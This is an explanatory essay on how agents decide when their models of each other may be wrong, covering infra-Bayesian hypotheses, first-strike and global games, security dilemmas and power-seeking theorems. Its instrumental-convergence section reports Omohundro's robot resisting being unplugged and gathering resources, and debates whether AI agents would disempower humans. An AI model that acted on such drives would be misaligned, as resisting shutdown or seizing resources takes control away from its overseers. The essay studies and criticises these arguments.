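A universal prior usually favours simpler environments, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them. For pure prediction the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no similar guarantee, because for any computable strategy, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that strategy would in every environment. In his thesis, Leike extended the construction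 to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own average expectation, by giving each environment a second version that punishes departures from the strategy.

These priors are contrived, and the proofs give no reason to think a real agent would have one. But a milder fear of ruin can also stop an agent from trying anything new. Leike and Hutter suggest countering false fears with extra exploration or optimism, but exploring can ruin an agent whose fears are justified.

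### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

So far, each agent has treated its list of hypotheses as complete. An agent could instead accept that it does not know enough to assign a probability to everything, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It can then represent what it knows by a set of probability distributions, without judging how likely each one is. Under the *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, the agent finds each strategy's lowest expected payoff across the set and picks the strategy for which this is highest.

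*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning that uses such sets as hypotheses. A hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, as the law of gravity describes how a stone falls but not who will drop it. The grain-of-truth problem is one of the main reasons for developing the theory, because an agent that cannot simulate an equally capable opponent may still notice some regularity in how that opponent behaves.

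Suppose A and B play matching pennies. In odd rounds, B chooses heads or tails by a method too complicated for A to model, and in each following even round it shows the opposite face. A needs only the hypothesis that B reverses its previous choice in every even round. A can then toss a coin in odd rounds, winning half of them on average, and win every even round. However B chooses in odd rounds, A wins three quarters of all rounds on average.

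A Bayesian that considers only fixed rates of heads, all equally likely at first, does much worse. After each pair of rounds, it has seen as many heads as tails. If B then shows heads, the Bayesian predicts heads for the next round, but B shows tails. The same happens with the faces reversed, so the Bayesian loses every even round.

Partial hypotheses can also support cooperation. One such hypothesis says that the opponent never defects first, but doesn't specify how it responds to a defection. This covers tit-for-tat, grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and uncountably many other strategies, so no prior could give each of them a positive weight. The worst response to a defection is to defect forever, so an agent that uses the worst-case rule makes the same calculation as the agent facing grim trigger, and cooperates if δ is at least one half.

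An infra-Bayesian agent can also spread its prior over several partial hypotheses. Suppose it gives probability p to "never defects first" and the rest to "might do anything", with a discount factor of 0.9. If it cooperates until the other defects, it is guaranteed at least 3 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. If it always defects, it is guaranteed at least 1.4 and 1. It should therefore cooperate if p is above about 6 per cent. The threshold was the same for the Bayesian that considered only grim trigger and permanent defection, because those two strategies are the worst cases of the two partial hypotheses.

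### What worst-case choice costs

If the true opponent is in the agent's set, the agent's expected payoff cannot fall below the minimum it calculated. But that minimum may be very low if the set is large. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks its opponent might do anything can guarantee itself a payoff of only 1 per round, by always defecting. Watching the opponent cooperate a thousand times would not raise this guarantee, because the set also contains an opponent that does this and then defects forever.

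Caution can also lower both players' payoffs when their interests coincide. In the left-or-right game, a player that rules nothing out chooses left a third of the time, which guarantees it an average payoff of 0.67 whatever the other does. Two such players get 0.67 each, although they could each get 2. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither can improve its payoff by changing strategy alone.

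The statistician Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule is less pessimistic. For each possible opponent, the agent calculates how far each plan falls short of the best plan against that opponent. It then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table, the opponent plays either grim trigger or permanent defection, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Plan | Payoff against grim trigger | Payoff against permanent defection | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
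|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other defects | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

An agent that follows the worst-case rule defects permanently, giving up the chance of 3 a round to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. An agent that minimises regret favours cooperation, and if it can randomise between the two plans, it chooses the cooperative one with a probability of 94 per cent. Two agents with the same information about their opponent can behave in opposite ways because they use different rules for deciding under ignorance.

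Minimising regret does not always favour cooperation, however. Suppose we add an opponent to the set that cooperates in the first round, then cooperates forever if the agent opened with defection and defects forever if it opened with cooperation. The cooperative plan could now fall short by 3.9, and the agent would choose it only 29 per cent of the time. Such an opponent seems implausible, but an agent that does not assign probabilities has to either exclude it or consider it as fully as any other.

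Minimax regret also makes planning harder. An ordinary Bayesian that reconsiders its plan partway through a game will find the rest of the plan still optimal, but an agent that minimises regret may want to abandon its plan after seeing a move it had already allowed for. To avoid this, it can choose a complete strategy before the game starts and stick to it.

### Games between agents with incomplete models

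Players that guard against the worst case do well against each other in games like matching pennies, where Foster and Young showed that perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other. In their version with snacks, A values a win on heads at 1.02 and a win on tails at 0.99. If A plays heads with a probability of about 0.4925, its expected payoff is just over 0.50 a round whatever B does. If B protects itself in the same way, and its prizes are also worth between 0.98 and 1.02, neither player could gain as much as 0.02 a round by changing its strategy. They reach an approximate equilibrium without knowing each other's tastes or making any forecasts.

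In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the payoff a player can guarantee itself is far below what the two players could achieve together. A theorem that worst-case learners eventually secure a payoff of 1 per round would add little, because a player can already guarantee that by always defecting.

Studying large populations instead of a fixed pair can give more informative results. In each round, players drawn at random from each population play a single game. Each player then has some chance of dying, and newcomers with no memories replace those that die. A fixed-point argument shows that every such system has at least one steady state, in which the mix of experiences in each population stays the same from round to round. In a steady state, each player faces a series of independent opponents whose moves follow a fixed distribution. If players can learn the best response to such a series,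 the steady states approach Nash equilibria as lifetimes lengthen.

This result applies to infra-Bayesian agents that can learn in this way, and also to much simpler ones, such as a player that assumes its next opponent will behave like a random past one. It leaves open whether a population that starts outside a steady state will ever reach one. It also does not settle the conjecture behind this research, that infra-Bayesian agents do better than Bayesian ones when the same players meet repeatedly.

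Cooperation is unlikely in these populations because a player that defects will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again, so nobody can reward or punish its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the steady states therefore approach mutual defection, even if every player has learned to predict its opponents as well as possible.

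## When doubt about the other side makes striking first rational

A player that misjudges an armed opponent may not survive to play again, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it would only lose some payoff. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, which gives the burglar a reason to shoot first. The householder can work this out, and so has a reason to shoot first too.

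### The first-strike game

Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to wait or strike, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's have the same structure.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | w | s |
| **A strikes** | f | b |

Assume that w is greater than f, so A would rather have peace than attack a peaceful rival. Assume also that b is greater than s, so if B is going to strike, A would rather strike too. Both waiting is then a Nash equilibrium, and so is both striking.

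If A thinks B will wait with probability q, it expects qw + (1 − q)s from waiting and qf + (1 − q)b from striking. Waiting is at least as good when q(w − f) ≥ (1 − q)(b − s), which we can rearrange as

q ≥ (b − s) / ((w − f) + (b − s)).

By striking, A saves b − s if B strikes and gives up w − f if B would have waited. Two pairs of agents that value peace equally can have very different thresholds.

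| | w | f | s | b | Lowest q at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable pair | 10 | 8 | −20 | −5 | 15/17, or about 0.88 |
| Resilient pair | 10 | 0 | −8 | −5 | 3/13, or about 0.23 |

An agent that forecasts q = 0.95 and maximises its expected payoff waits in either pair. In the vulnerable pair, it expects 8.5 from waiting and 7.35 from striking.

Suppose the agent suspects that its hypotheses leave out the real opponent, so it allows for an error of 0.1 in its forecast and uses the worst-case rule. Both actions have their lowest expected payoff at q = 0.85. At that value, a vulnerable agent's expected payoff is 5.5 from waiting and 6.05 from striking, so it strikes. A resilient agent's is 7.3 from waiting and −0.75 from striking, so it waits, and it would keep waiting unless it allowed for an error of more than about 0.72.

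The vulnerable agent strikes because of its decision rule as well as its doubt. A Bayesian that considered every value of q from 0.85 to 1 equally likely would estimate q at 0.925 and wait. An agent that minimises regret would also favour waiting, because waiting would leave it at most 0.55 worse off than the better action, while striking could leave it 2 worse off. But a worst-case agent that thinks its rival might do anything strikes in both pairs, because it compares only s with b.

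Doubt can also prevent an attack. Suppose that w = 10, f = 12, s = −8 and b = −20, so an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival, but mutual war is its worst outcome. With q = 0.95, it expects 10.4 from striking and 9.1 from waiting, so a Bayesian strikes. A worst-case agent that allows for an error of 0.1 in q waits, because its worst-case payoff is 7.2 from striking and 7.3 from waiting. This is a version of Chicken. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of models of conflict, contrasts Chicken, where a lack of fear leads to aggression, with games like the first-strike game, where fear leads to aggression. It finds that a large advantage from moving first tends to produce the second kind of game.

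### Whether fears build on each other

Schelling wanted to know whether a small temptation to attack could grow as each side considered what the other feared. In his version of the game, peace is worth 1 to each side, striking alone is worth h, waiting while the other strikes is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side has some probability P of attacking when it should not, for example by mistake, and both sides know these probabilities.

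He found that either the only attacks are the mistaken ones or both sides attack for certain, so the fears do not build up gradually. Waiting is best as long as the other side's P is below 1 − h, the same threshold as above. If h is one half and both sides' P is 0.2, both wait and each expects a payoff of 0.64. If B's P rises to 0.8, A strikes in self-defence, and B foresees this and strikes too.

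Fears can grow gradually if both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms, and in Schelling's model a false alarm triggers a real attack. If A feels less safe, it may make its system more sensitive. This makes A more dangerous to B, which then has a reason to do the same.

Suppose each side has a 4 per cent chance of attacking when it fears nothing from the other, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the other side's chance of attacking. Both chances then settle at 8 per cent. If the increase is 0.9 of a point instead, they settle at 40 per cent, and if it is a full point or more, they keep growing. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two sides' increases per point is less than one.

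### How small differences in judgement can unravel peace

Schelling's agents know each other's payoffs, but in a *global game* each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that even tiny errors can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

We can see how this works by making the vulnerable pair slightly unsure of w, the value of peace. Its true value is 10. Each agent gets its own estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and initially considered all values equally likely. Both can therefore be practically certain that peace is worth more than the 8 they would get from a successful attack. They might still reason as follows:

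1. An agent with an estimate below 8 would strike whatever it expected the other to do.
2. An agent with an estimate just above 8 would think there was nearly an even chance that the other's estimate was below 8. Peace would be worth only slightly more to it than an attack, so it would strike too. With these payoffs, any agent with an estimate below about 8.3 would strike.
3. An agent with an estimate just above 8.3 would fear agents with estimates below 8.3, which moves the boundary up to about 8.5. The boundary passes 10 in the tenth round of this reasoning.

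Both agents therefore strike, although each is almost certain that both would be better off waiting. The boundary keeps rising until it reaches 23. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the boundary sees an even chance that the other's estimate is lower, and at even odds it waits only if w is at least f + b − s. More precise estimates make each step smaller but don't change where the boundary stops. For the resilient pair, f + b − s is only 3, so they can remain at peace when the true value is 10.

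The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call an equilibrium *risk-dominant* in a symmetric game like this one if each player's action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Striking is risk-dominant for the vulnerable pair, whose threshold is above one half, and waiting is risk-dominant for the resilient pair, whose threshold is below one half. For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson prove that as the errors shrink to zero, this kind of reasoning forces the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

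The full result requires that, for each action, there are some possible payoffs at which it is best whatever the other player does. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) illustrates this with two investors. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays 0. Investing is always best if θ is above 1, and not investing is always best if θ is below 0. With noisy estimates of θ, the reasoning starts from these two ranges and works inward, until each investor invests only if its estimate is above one half. In the first-strike game, striking is always the best reply to a strike, however valuable peace is, so above 23 peace is possible but the reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

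Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar collapse, which they call the *Hobbesian trap*, when agents are unsure of each other's willingness to attack. In a numerical example of their model, suppose peace is worth 0.5 to each agent. In a war, each agent loses 0.28, and an agent that strikes first has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1. Striking alone is then worth 0.52, waiting while the other strikes is worth −0.08, and both striking is worth 0.22. An agent that strikes also loses an amount known only to itself, drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.29.

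About 7 per cent of agents have a cost below 0.02 and would attack even a peaceful rival. The rest prefer peace, but would strike if they were sure their rival would. A 7 per cent risk is enough to make agents with costs up to 0.039 strike, which raises the risk to about 14 per cent and leads more agents to strike. By the twentieth round of this reasoning, every agent strikes, although all would be better off if nobody did.

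The result changes if some agents would never strike. If the private cost ranged up to 0.6, half of the agents would prefer to wait even if they expected an attack. About 3 per cent would attack a peaceful rival, and fear would raise the share that attack only to about 6 per cent.

### When weapons deter and when they do not

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies the theory of global games to armed groups that decide in every period whether to attack. Each group receives π for each period of peace. An attack by either side ends the game, with payoffs that depend on who struck first. In the notation of the first-strike game, w is the value of permanent peace, π/(1 − δ).

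If both groups know all the payoffs, peace can last if and only if w is at least f. The other two payoffs, b and s, don't matter because neither group fears a surprise attack in a peaceful equilibrium. Under *strategic risk*, where each group has its own slightly different estimate of the value of peace, w must exceed f + b − s. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call f − w the predatory motive for attacking and b − s the pre-emptive motive, which matters only under strategic risk.

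More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, which lowers f. When the groups know all the payoffs, this always helps keep the peace. Under strategic risk, more weapons can make peace harder to sustain if they harm a group caught by surprise much more than one that strikes. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs.

| Weapons on each side | f | b | s | Value of peace needed if all is known | Value of peace needed under strategic risk |
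|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 0 | −4 | 8 | 12 |
| Moderate | 6 | −5 | −20 | 6 | 21 |
| Overwhelming | −90 | −95 | −100 | −90 | −85 |

If peace is worth 15, it can survive with few weapons or overwhelming ones, but not with a moderate number. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their model takes the number of weapons as given, so it doesn't cover how groups decide to build them.

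Equal strength can also make peace harder. When the groups' payoffs differ, peace survives strategic risk if each group values it above a successful attack and

(w − f₁)(w − f₂) > (b₁ − s₁)(b₂ − s₂).

For two moderately armed groups in the table, the left side is 9 × 9 = 81 and the right side is 15 × 15 = 225, so peace fails. If one group is much stronger, it might get 12 from striking first, 11 from a simultaneous attack and 10 if the other strikes first, while the weaker group gets −10, −11 and −12 in the same cases. The left side is then 3 × 25 = 75 and the right side is 1, so peace can survive. Neither group gains much by striking early, because the stronger one will probably win either way. But the weaker group must still be able to make an attack unprofitable, because the stronger group would attack if that got it 16 instead of the 15 it gets from peace.

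### What a grain-of-truth failure adds

None of these results requires a grain-of-truth failure. In an equilibrium of a global game, the players know each other's strategies but not each other's private estimates, so ordinary uncertainty can be enough to cause a first strike.

A grain-of-truth failure can make the forecast q wrong in a way that evidence does not correct. Suppose B is always peaceful, and A watches B deal with a hundred other agents before meeting it. If A's only hypotheses are that B attacks 15 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, A becomes almost certain of 15 per cent. That puts q at 0.85, so A strikes if it is vulnerable. A would probably have waited if its hypotheses had included a peaceful B. An agent that considers only peaceful opponents makes the opposite error and waits even when its rival is about to strike.

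Agents without a reliable model of each other also lack the shared knowledge that Schelling gave his players. He first tried to describe each side's fear as a series of probabilities, starting with the chance that the other side wants to attack, then the chance that it thinks we do, and so on. He abandoned this approach because each probability required a separate guess, with nothing to link it to the others. In his main model, both sides know the probability of a mistaken attack and can work out the rest from it. Without that knowledge, each agent may reach a different conclusion about how afraid the other is.

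Being unable to model the other agent in depth could even preserve peace. In the vulnerable pair, the boundary below which an agent strikes takes ten rounds of reasoning to pass 10. If each agent reasons for only three rounds, it strikes only when its estimate is below about 8.8, so two agents with estimates near 10 would both wait.

Agents can also reach the risk-dominant outcome without these rounds. Morris and Shin show that a player in such games can treat the other's two choices as equally likely and choose the best response. An agent with no usable hypothesis about its rival might do the same, striking if it belonged to the vulnerable pair and waiting if it belonged to the resilient pair.

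### Attacks that end the game

Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with a grain of truth eventually forecast each other well, but that may come too late if a decisive attack can end the game in the first round.

Suppose the vulnerable agents will meet repeatedly, and each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will always wait and a 20 per cent chance that it will strike at once. Each expects 4 from waiting and 5.4 from striking, so both strike and get −5. A single peaceful round would have convinced each that the other would always wait. Each had a grain of truth, because it gave the other's actual strategy a 20 per cent probability. Their play is a Nash equilibrium, but they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

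A longer future can also make an attack more attractive, because an agent that waits through many rounds gives its rival many chances to attack. Schelling considers a game in which the sides take turns and each has a small chance of attacking by mistake on every turn. If the risk is high enough and the game long enough, the first player attacks immediately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players who care more about the future have more to gain from cooperation.

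Suppose an agent in the vulnerable pair gets 10 if neither side has attacked by the end of the game, and its rival has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in each round. Striking at once is worth 7.87. Waiting throughout is worth 7.96 if the game lasts seven rounds but only 7.68 if it lasts eight, so the agent should wait in the shorter game and strike at once in the longer one. With the resilient pair's payoffs, striking at once is better only if the game lasts at least 82 rounds. These figures assume that a strike ends the danger permanently. If the rival could recover and retaliate, f would be lower and waiting would look better.

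### War between agents that predict each other perfectly

A rival explanation is that wars happen because the two sides cannot bind themselves to an agreement, even if they predict each other correctly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war destroys things of value, both sides should be able to find a settlement that leaves them better off than fighting. He argues that rational states fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. They have private information about their strength or resolve and incentives to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement.

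A large first-strike advantage is enough to create the second problem. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of its value, and whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning what remains. An equal split gives each side 0.5 and a simultaneous attack gives each an average of 0.4, so both would sign a binding agreement to split equally. But striking first is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so without a binding agreement each side attacks even if it is certain the other will wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and predicting the other side more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to attack.

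If the first striker had only a 60 per cent chance of winning, striking alone would be worth 0.48. Because f would then be less than w, neither side would want to attack a rival that was sure to wait. Prediction would therefore matter, and an agent would wait if it thought the other was at least 80 per cent likely to wait. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, so they should seldom cause wars on their own. That leaves more room for mistaken forecasts to matter, though other commitment problems can also lead to war.

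Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10 per cent chance from the next round on. War again destroys a fifth of the value, this time in every round, and the winner keeps the rest forever. Fighting now is worth an average of 0.4 a round to A. Once B is stronger, it can offer A as little as 0.08 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, A would average only 0.17 a round even if B gave it everything in the first round. A therefore attacks now. Both would prefer to share equally forever, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep sharing equally after becoming stronger.

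The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states that fear a rival will build superintelligent AI first. It describes commitment problems as a larger source of danger than private information.

Powell also gives historical reasons to doubt that poor information explains most long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though the two sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve fairly well after a few years of fighting. Powell accepts that uncertainty about Hitler's aims was important earlier in the 1930s, but late in the decade Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain about them. Learning to predict a rival can therefore make war more likely, if one learns that no acceptable concession would satisfy it.

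A binding agreement could prevent wars caused by fear as well as those caused by commitment problems. If it made B unable to attack, A would have no reason to pre-empt, however poor its model of B. Such agreements are hard to enforce between agents that can disable each other. Schelling considers an agreement to make both sides' warning systems less sensitive, which would reduce the risk of a false alarm. Neither side could easily check the other's settings, because the settings depend partly on how long that side would wait for confirmation in a crisis. If a breach led to an attack, the side that was attacked could no longer claim damages.

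## Gathering power as insurance against agents one cannot predict

An agent that fears another can attack it, but it can also gather resources or build defences so that it loses less if the other turns hostile. A well-known argument holds that capable agents would tend to gather power anyway, whatever their goals, but most versions leave out other agents that react.

### The instrumental convergence argument

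Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully because of drives, which are tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to win as many chess games as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also play better with more computing power and money.

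The same argument gives the robot a reason to harden itself against damage, keep backups of its data in different places, and guard against intrusion and deception. Most of these measures would help against many kinds of attacker, including ones the robot has never thought of.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more generally. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means because they are useful for many goals.

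### The POWER measure

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal version of the argument. An agent moves through a finite set of states, each of which has a reward. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. With a discount factor δ,

POWER(s) = ((1 − δ)/δ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V(s) is the total discounted reward, including R(s), that the best strategy would earn from that state on, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards that the agent can still influence, and the factor in front turns them into a weighted average.

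Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of one half. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, its POWER is two thirds, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can stay where it is or visit a second state from which it must return immediately, its POWER is 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9.

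The main theorems concern how many reward functions favour one option over another. Suppose a very patient agent will end up either shut down or in one of three states that require it to stay active. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying active is better in the other 18. More generally, if one set of possible end states contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller.

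They also show that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − δ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore gains little POWER by building a reserve today if it can always build one tomorrow. It has more reason to hurry if a rival might take away that chance.

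But the model has only one decision-maker, so other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed responses to whatever that decision-maker does. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that we do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### From useful to pursued

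Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a step in Bostrom's argument. It may be true that power would help an agent achieve its goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity takes a still stronger argument. (He made much the same case earlier, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.)

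Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much by counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the shutdown state in the example above with nine connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Nine of the twelve end states are now harmless, so three quarters of the possible arrangements favour entering them. Either real agents would choose this way, in which case designers could easily make them safe, or the number of end states is a poor guide to their behaviour. He adds that training does not assign values to outcomes at random, so it matters little what an agent would do if its values were rearranged.

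Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it than the other. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of options can predict which one such an agent will probably choose.

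His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 prefers the first kind, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, because its expected value is 0.25 instead of 0.11.

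Defensive power mostly protects an agent from a few very bad outcomes, so we should expect agents to seek it more if they are content with most possible outcomes. An agent that is satisfied only by one unlikely outcome has less to protect and may prefer to take risks.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow is also sceptical of the broad thesis, but finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. An unpredictable rival is one source of chance, so this bias might favour defence. But it need not favour gathering resources, since an agent can also reduce its risk by avoiding the rival.

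Thorstad's objection is weaker against the claim that agents will build modest reserves than against the claim that they will seek domination. For example, someone who would never rob a bank may still keep savings in case of trouble.

### A reserve against exploitation

Suppose an agent is about to deal with another that may cooperate or exploit it. The first agent can build a reserve beforehand, which takes resources but limits the damage if the other exploits it.

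| | The other cooperates | The other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **No reserve** | 100 | 20 |
| **Reserve** | 90 | 60 |

If the chance of exploitation is p, the agent expects 100 − 80p without a reserve and 90 − 30p with one. The reserve is worth building if p is above 0.2.

Doubt about its own hypotheses can push an agent over this threshold. Suppose the opponents it can imagine would exploit it 10 per cent of the time, which is too rarely for it to build. If it also gives a 15 per cent chance that the real opponent is unlike any of them, and pessimistically assumes that such an opponent would certainly exploit it, p rises to 23.5 per cent and the agent builds. It doesn't need to know what the unimagined opponent would do, because the reserve limits the loss in any case.

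An agent insures against opponents missing from its list only if it recognises that the list may be incomplete. A Bayesian agent that gives such opponents no probability becomes confident in whichever listed hypothesis fits least badly, as in Berk's theorem. If that hypothesis puts the risk at 10 per cent, the agent does not keep a reserve.

Both rules for choosing without probabilities favour building the reserve here. Under the worst-case rule, the agent's worst outcome is 60 with the reserve and 20 without it. Under minimax regret, its maximum regret is 10 if it builds and 40 if it does not. These results assume that the other agent does not react to the reserve. In the first-strike game, an agent that thinks its rival might do anything strikes in both pairs under the worst-case rule. Under minimax regret, it strikes in the vulnerable pair, where its maximum regret is 15 for waiting and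 2 for striking, but waits in the resilient pair, where its maximum regret is 3 for waiting and 10 for striking.

### When the other agent reacts

The other agent may see the reserve and wonder what it is for. If building it raises the chance of exploitation from p to p + Δ, the reserve pays only if

90 − 30(p + Δ) > 100 − 80p,

which we can rearrange as p > 0.2 + 0.6Δ. If Δ is 0.3, p must exceed 0.38, almost twice the original threshold. An agent that puts p at 0.3 should build a reserve if the other will ignore it, but not if the other will react this strongly.

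A reserve can also deter or provoke exploitation. If it would stop all exploitation, the agent gets 90 for certain, and building is worthwhile when p is above 0.125. If it would make exploitation certain, the agent gets 60, and building is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5. When p is between these two values, the agent cannot decide well from its current risk alone. It also has to predict how the other agent would respond to a reserve that has not been built yet, and even a grain of truth does not guarantee that such predictions are accurate.

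We can list the possible reactions as four kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | 90 |
| Always exploits | 20 | 60 |
| Exploits only if it sees a reserve | 100 | 60 |
| Exploits only if it sees none | 20 | 90 |

The worst-case rule still favours building, because the lowest payoff is still 60 with a reserve and 20 without one. Minimax regret supports building less strongly than before. The agent could now regret building by as much as 40, if the reserve provokes the other agent, and not building by as much as 70, if a reserve would have deterred it. If the agent thinks deterrence is impossible, the maximum regret is 40 for both choices, and minimax regret favours neither.

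An agent whose hypotheses leave out such reactions can create the danger it fears. Suppose the other agent exploits it in 10 per cent of rounds when the first agent has no reserve and in 40 per cent when it has one, but the first agent believes the rate is fixed. If it starts without a reserve, it learns that the rate is 10 per cent and correctly stays without one, earning 92 a round on average. If it starts with a reserve, it learns that the rate is 40 per cent. It then expects that giving up the reserve would lower its average payoff from 78 to 68, but doing so would actually raise it to 92.

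If the rates are 30 and 60 per cent instead, the agent builds a reserve even if it starts without one. It expects to earn 81 a round with a reserve and 76 without one, but it gets 72 because exploitation increases. The increase makes it more confident that it was right to build, because it now thinks it would earn only 52 without the reserve. An agent that considered whether others might be reacting to its reserve could give up the reserve for a few rounds, see what happened, and rebuild it afterwards.

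### The security dilemma

If both agents can build reserves, each one's precautions may make the other more suspicious. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A will exploit it. A then builds a reserve, and B cannot tell whether the reserve is for defence or attack, so B raises its estimate to 40 per cent. That is above the 0.38 threshold, so B builds a reserve too, even if it expects A to react with Δ = 0.3. Both agents now get at most 90 instead of 100, and each has more reason to worry about the other.

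International relations scholars call this the *security dilemma*. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes it as a situation where many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. He argues that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. In the example, a clearly defensive reserve would have a smaller Δ.

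The kind of reserve also affects the temptation to strike first. If a reserve raises the vulnerable agent's payoff when attacked from −20 to −8, the agent needs to be only 60 per cent confident, rather than 88 per cent, that its rival will wait before it will wait too. A reserve that makes the agent's own first strike more profitable raises the required confidence.

Baliga and Sjöström applied this reasoning to weapons in their 2004 paper *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Two sides decide at the same time whether to arm. As in the Hobbesian trap, fear of the few types of player that always arm can make an arms race certain.

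The same paper also shows that if the types that always arm are rare enough, and the two sides can exchange messages before deciding whether to arm, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race is unlikely. This holds even though the messages aren't binding and don't directly affect either side's payoffs. In that equilibrium, however, both sides know which types would send which messages. Agents without a reliable model of each other may lack this knowledge, and they might then learn no more from a reassuring message than from silence.

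### How a spiral can end

Fear does not have to keep growing. *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models two groups whose members act in turn, generation after generation. Each group is either a bad type that always acts aggressively or a type that prefers peace but responds to aggression with aggression. Sometimes a peaceful act looks aggressive, which can start a conflict between two peaceful groups. Later generations know little about how the conflict began.

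The groups' uncertainty about how their conflict began eventually helps to end it. In a simplified version, suppose each group initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad, and one peaceful act in twenty looks aggressive. If the first act looks aggressive, the chance that the other group is bad rises to 69 per cent. But by the thirtieth act, there is a 79 per cent chance that a misreading would have started a conflict between peaceful groups. Aggression at that point is therefore weak evidence that the other group is bad, and the chance that it is bad is only about 12 per cent.

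If these groups used the reserve's original threshold of 0.2, they would build reserves in response to apparent aggression in the first eleven acts, but not after that. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful group eventually tries a peaceful act. If the other group is also peaceful and reads the act correctly, the conflict ends, and peace lasts until another misreading starts a new one.

The groups recover because their hypotheses include the possibility that they misread each other. A group that was certain it always read the other correctly would take the first apparent attack as proof that the other was bad, and would never change its mind, however long the conflict lasted. So a conflict that starts with one mistaken observation can last much longer if the groups' hypotheses leave out such mistakes.

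### Power among several agents

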